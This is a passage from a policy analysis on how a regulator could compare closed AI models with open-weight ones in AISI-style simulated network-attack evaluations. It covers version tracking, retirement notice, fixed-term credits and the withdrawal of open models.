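A finding compares two specific versions, but a developer can replace a closed model without changing its name. In UK AISI's first tests, Mythos Preview completed the simulated network in three of ten runs. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a later version completed it in six of ten and was the first model to complete a second, harder network. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* explains that some benchmark comparisons had used the early version, which was about as good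 at hacking as GPT-5.5. A regulator who compared an open model with the early version could have declared a match too soon.

Each finding should therefore name the exact versions, and the developer should report changes that might affect the finding. Tse and colleagues recommend new tests after a material change in a model's training data, later training, architecture, tools or form of release. They wrote the list for open-weight developers, but it suits closed models equally well. Testing every small update would be expensive, so the regulator could require new tests only for updates likely to change the score by more than the margin.

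The evaluator may also need a version that the developer wants to retire. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026), a study of fairness audits, found that developers promise customers between zero and six months' notice before shutting down a generally available model. Mistral gave three months' notice for one model instead of the promised six, and OpenAI also gave less notice than it had promised for a version of GPT-4.1. A regulator could require developers to keep each designated version available to evaluators until any review is over. The developer would have to maintain old software and keep some hardware free to run it.

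Updates could also undermine a fixed term. If every new version started a new six-month term, a company could keep its credit indefinitely by making a small change every five months. To prevent this, a new version should get a new term only if it beats the best open model by more than the margin. The regulator would then have to test each version before granting the term.

### Open models that are withdrawn

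The developer of an open model may later delete its files, tighten its licence or come under a government ban. People would still have the copies they had downloaded, so the model's withdrawal should not normally revive a credit that has ended.

Licence terms should not affect the finding either. Moonshot published Kimi K3 under a custom licence, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, but a criminal who breaks into computers is unlikely to obey it. A strict licence can therefore keep a model from defenders such as hospitals, which would obey the terms, without stopping attackers from using it.

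A published model may not remain available to every attacker. Its developer might remove it within hours, before many people have copied it. Or it might be so large that most attackers can reach it only through hosting companies, which then stop offering it. The regulator could presume that any published model remains available unless the closed developer proves otherwise for a particular group of attackers. Proving that nobody is sharing a file is difficult, so some developers would lose a credit they still deserved. A developer that proves its case should get a new credit from the date of the decision, so that its duties do not change back and forth while the evidence is in dispute.
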